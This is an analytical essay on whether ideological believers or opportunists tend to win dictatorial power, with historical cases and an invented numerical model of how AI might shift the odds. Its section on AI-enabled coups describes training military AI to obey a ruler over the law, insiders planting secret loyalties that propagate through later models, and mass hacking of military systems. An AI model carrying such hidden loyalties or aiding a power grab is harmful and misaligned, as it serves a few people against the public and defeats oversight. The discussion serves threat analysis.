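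Walter also writes that leaders need at least some true believers, who join early and fight hard. Those believers can later turn on a leader who abandons the doctrine. An opportunist with an army of believers may have to keep enforcing a doctrine he would privately like to drop.

### Stalin

Stalin is a good test because scholars have long suspected him of cynicism. In the 1920s he sided with Kamenev and Zinoviev against Trotsky, and then with Bukharin against Kamenev and Zinoviev. Finally he turned on Bukharin, who wanted to keep private farming. On the cynical view, he forced the peasants into collective farms to defeat Bukharin, the last obstacle to his personal rule.

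Kotkin disagrees, partly because of what he found in formerly secret Soviet papers. In Jack's *Interview with Stephen Kotkin*, he says that behind closed doors the Bolsheviks "talked like Communists", discussing class warfare and finance capital. He told Princeton Alumni Weekly, in *Faculty Book*, that Stalin held his convictions deeply and acted on them.

The secret documents are weaker evidence than they first appear. Stalin's colleagues were also his rivals, and any of them could have used an admission of doubt against him, so even a cynic had reason to talk like a communist in a closed meeting. In *Just like that*, Fitzpatrick (2018) warns that Stalin's public statements were often deliberately misleading and that his personal archive is "so beautifully crafted as to be a work of art". Kotkin himself grants that one can't take everything in the secret documents at face value.

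Stalin's sacrifices for communism are more convincing evidence that he believed in it. He was an excellent student at a seminary in Tiflis, Georgia, and could have expected a respectable career. Instead he spent almost 17 years in the underground, in prison and in exile, and begged acquaintances for money. His only legal job before the revolution was recording the temperature at an observatory. An ambitious young man who cared only about power would hardly have chosen a small illegal party full of police agents. But he may have drifted into revolutionary politics at first. The historian Ronald Suny says in Meduza's *Bolshevik politics was warfare* (2023) that Stalin's seminary in some ways produced more revolutionaries than priests, and that a kind of Marxism was the usual ideology of local dissidents.

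According to Kotkin, collectivization destabilized Stalin's own dictatorship, the country lost more than half its livestock, and five to seven million people died in the famine. In March 1930, with peasants in revolt, Stalin blamed overzealous officials and let millions of households leave the collective farms. Bukharin was already beaten by then, so someone who had wanted collectivization only as a weapon against him could have stopped there, but Stalin soon resumed it.

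DeLong (2025), in *Stephen Kotkin on Stalinism as (Mostly) Politics & (Lessly) Psychopathology*, stresses that the whole party wanted to abolish capitalism, down to the village market and the private blacksmith's forge. More than 85% of the population still lived in a countryside that ran largely on markets. So belief in communism doesn't by itself explain why Stalin collectivized and Bukharin would not have. Kotkin argues that nobody else had the will to continue through a famine. Davies and Harris, two historians of Stalinism, note that earlier scholars of totalitarianism gave little weight to the ideas or personality of individual leaders. Stalin's case suggests that those scholars were mistaken, and that a believer can win by changing allies as readily as any opportunist.

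### Hitler

Two British historians disagreed about Hitler in much the same way. Alan Bullock's *Hitler: A Study in Tyranny* (1952) portrayed him as an adventurer who wanted power and used whatever ideas would get it. Hugh Trevor-Roper, who had investigated Hitler's death for British intelligence, thought this was a serious mistake. He believed Hitler had formed a coherent and horrible set of ideas by the 1920s and meant what he said.

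Bullock could point to considerable evidence that Hitler was an opportunist. Hitler dropped most of his party's anti-capitalist promises to win over industrialists and the army, and in 1939 he made a pact with the Soviet Union, the communist state he had spent his career denouncing. But in 1941 he broke the pact and invaded. If his anti-communism had been merely opportunistic, he would have had less reason to start a second major war while Britain was still fighting him.

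His treatment of the Jews is even harder to explain as opportunism. The Nazis murdered people whose labour they badly needed, and in 1944, as they were losing the war, they deported more than 400,000 Jews from Hungary within about two months. By 29 April 1945, the day before he killed himself, Hitler had nothing to gain from pretending, but he still dictated a testament that day telling Germany's future leaders to uphold the racial laws.

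Bullock later gave ideology much more weight and came to see Hitler as an actor who believed in his own part. If he is right, someone may begin as an opportunist and end as a believer. Vaidis and colleagues found a much smaller shift of this kind in people who wrote essays against their own views.

### How most dictators arise

Stalin and Hitler are far better known than most dictators, and they may not be typical. In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), the political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz found that dictatorships since the Second World War most commonly began with a coup. Military officers carry out most coups, and because they already command troops, they don't need an ideology to recruit them.

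Lenin, Mao and Khomeini all came to power by force. Their cases show that fanatics who win power tend to use force, but they don't show that most people who use force are fanatics. In the data of Lachapelle and colleagues, revolutionary regimes were only 5% of authoritarian regimes, but because they last longer, they account for about an eighth of all the years of authoritarian rule (18 regimes × 40 years = 720, out of 720 + 337 × 15 = 5,775). This share is a poor measure of how many rulers were believers, since it leaves out Hitler and counts every cautious official who later inherited a revolutionary state. Still, it suggests that believers like Lenin are a minority among dictators.

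Not every dictator has absolute power. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), found that about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008 were removed by insiders in coups. A dictator escapes this danger by taking power gradually. His allies can't be sure what he is doing, and rebelling is risky, so they often wait until he is too strong to remove. Stalin gained power this way, as did rulers with little or no ideology.

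Geddes, Wright and Frantz add that a dictator can concentrate power more easily when his supporters are divided, because he can play them off against each other. A disciplined party can restrain him, as Vietnam's did. So the organization that helps believers win power may also stop any one of them from gaining absolute power.

The two books together suggest that opportunists win ordinary dictatorships more often than believers do, but that believers are overrepresented among the few rulers who remade whole societies. Neither book classifies dictators by whether they believed what they said, so neither can establish which type wins more often.

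### When AI replaces the followers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could make coups easier by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part. Hadshar develops the argument in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, which describes three ways of gaining control of enough military AI for a coup:

- **Open loyalty.** A government trains military AI systems to obey the head of state instead of the law.
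- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company builds in a hidden loyalty to himself. If those systems help to build the next generation, they can pass the loyalty on, and it may eventually reach the army.
- **Hacking.** A company or country far ahead in cyberattack takes over or disables many military systems at once.

The force might not have to be large. A few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading other units not to intervene.

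The candidates for absolute power would no longer be mainly generals and leaders of mass movements. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) names a country's enemies, people at the companies that build its automated military, and politicians already in office. Few people may have access to the best AI systems. 80,000 Hours points out that companies already use some models internally without releasing them, and that a company that automated its own AI research might pull far ahead of its rivals.

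Even a modest lead could become decisive if growth keeps accelerating. Suppose a group's output is 1/*y*, where *y* is the number of years before it reaches some limit, and one group is a year ahead of another. The leader produces 11% more when the follower has ten years to go, and twice as much when the follower has two years to go.

Some of these people might rule without a coup. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue and voters grow rich, while a few oligarchs make the important decisions. Such a group would probably contain few people willing to die for a cause. But *New 80k problem profile* argues that it is hard for one person to take sole control without a power grab.

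Power may also stay spread out. Competition could give everyone access to similar AI systems, and most powerful people have good reason to stop any one of them from ruling the rest. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because they will be unable to align or punish AI agents that break the law and automation will leave them with many redundant and angry citizens. That anger would matter less to a ruler with a reliable automated army, but a ruler who can't make AI reliably loyal may lose control along with everyone else.

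If AI could do the work followers do now, believers would lose one of their main advantages. Devoted followers are valuable because ordinary ones are lazy, expensive and disloyal, and AI that obeyed whoever controlled it would have none of these problems. Opportunists would also lose most of the reasons Walter gives for adopting an extreme creed, since they would have no recruits to inspire or screen.

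### An invented example

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 1,000 people near power include 50 believers, 150 opportunists and 800 people loyal to existing institutions. If 20% of the believers, 10% of the opportunists and 0.5% of the loyalists attempt a takeover, they make 10, 15 and 4 attempts. Suppose also that believers succeed 30% of the time because of their devoted followers, and everyone else succeeds 10% of the time. The expected numbers of successful takeovers are 3, 1.5 and 0.4, so believers make up 61% of the expected winners despite being only 5% of the people near power.

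Now suppose AI gives everyone the same 30% chance:

| | Believers | Opportunists | Loyal to institutions | Total | Believers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 4.9 | 61% |
| AI raises everyone to 30% | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 34% |
| The same, and twice as many opportunists try | 3.0 | 9.0 | 1.2 | 13.2 | 23% |
| AI triples everyone's chances | 9.0 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 14.7 | 61% |

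When AI raises everyone's chance of success to 30%, opportunists become 52% of the winners. More opportunists would probably also try, because the prize would only have to be worth 2.3 times the loss to justify an attempt, down from nine times at a 10% chance. The third row therefore doubles their attempts.

The believers' share of winners falls from 61% to 34%, but the expected number of believers who win stays at three, because AI adds other winners without removing any believers. If a single takeover ended the contest for good, the extra competitors would reduce the believers' chances somewhat, since one of them might take over first. The believers' share also doesn't have to fall. In the last row, AI helps everyone in proportion, so believers win the same share as before and win three times as often.

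The results depend heavily on who starts out near power. If companies and governments kept believers away from the most capable systems, the 50 might fall to 10. But those doing the vetting would have to recognize believers, and a patient one can go years without revealing their beliefs.

### Dark traits in both groups

Believers and opportunists may both be narcissistic, manipulative, callous or sadistic. These dark traits describe how a person treats others, while belief concerns what he wants power for. Someone with none of these traits can do terrible things for a cause he sincerely believes in, and many ruthless people have no cause. The traits fit the opportunist better in one respect, because narcissists and psychopaths tend to put themselves first.

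The traits may help people win in either case. Davidson thinks that people's respect for the law and for others' freedom affects whether they seize power more than their long-term goals do. If so, those who try will tend to lack that respect, whatever they believe. AI could weaken this selection by making takeovers less bloody, so that people who would never order a massacre might attempt a takeover. It could also strengthen the selection, because a plotter with an automated army would not have to win over thousands of people and so would not need to seem trustworthy.

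It is hard to check how common dark traits have been among rulers, because biographers often infer a ruler's cruelty from the atrocities he ordered and then use the cruelty to explain the atrocities. Ordering murders can be useful to a dictator, so better evidence comes from before he had power or from acts that gained him nothing.

The worst case is probably a ruler who is both a believer and a sadist. He believes, because of his ideology, that his enemies deserve to suffer, and he also enjoys their suffering. He therefore has two reasons to keep hurting them after they stop being a threat, and correcting his doctrine would remove only one.

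### Is an opportunist easier to correct?

An opportunist should be more willing than a committed believer to change policy. Mengistu Haile Mariam ruled Ethiopia as a Marxist-Leninist while the Soviet Union armed him. In March 1990, with Soviet help ending and rebels advancing, he abandoned Marxism-Leninism and announced a mixed economy. But he did not offer to step down, and he stayed in power until he fled the country the following year.

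The same flexibility can make things worse. Mussolini's Fascist Party had Jewish members for most of its history, but in 1938, as he drew closer to Hitler, he introduced laws that drove Jews out of schools and public jobs. An opportunist who gives up persecution because it no longer serves him may resume it if his interests change.

Once nobody can remove an opportunist from power, he no longer needs a creed to justify his rule or believers to defend it, so he could drop a cruel doctrine without risk. But if AI systems already enforce the old rules, and those rules don't inconvenience him, he may leave them in place.

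Preference idealization could fail with either kind of ruler. A fanatic may refuse to reflect because he thinks it sinful, while an opportunist may just find it boring. One advantage of the opportunist's indifference is that he might let other people decide things that don't affect him, such as how distant societies live, whereas a fanatic would insist on his own answer. But those people couldn't stop the opportunist if he later changed his mind.

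An opportunist is likely to be least open to changing his mind about power itself. He could accept that his economic policy is foolish, that his official religion is false and that his prisoners are innocent, and act on all of it while remaining in charge. But if he accepted that he ought to let other people remove him, acting on that would mean giving up the one thing he wanted all along. A committed believer might at least be persuaded that his cause would do better without him.
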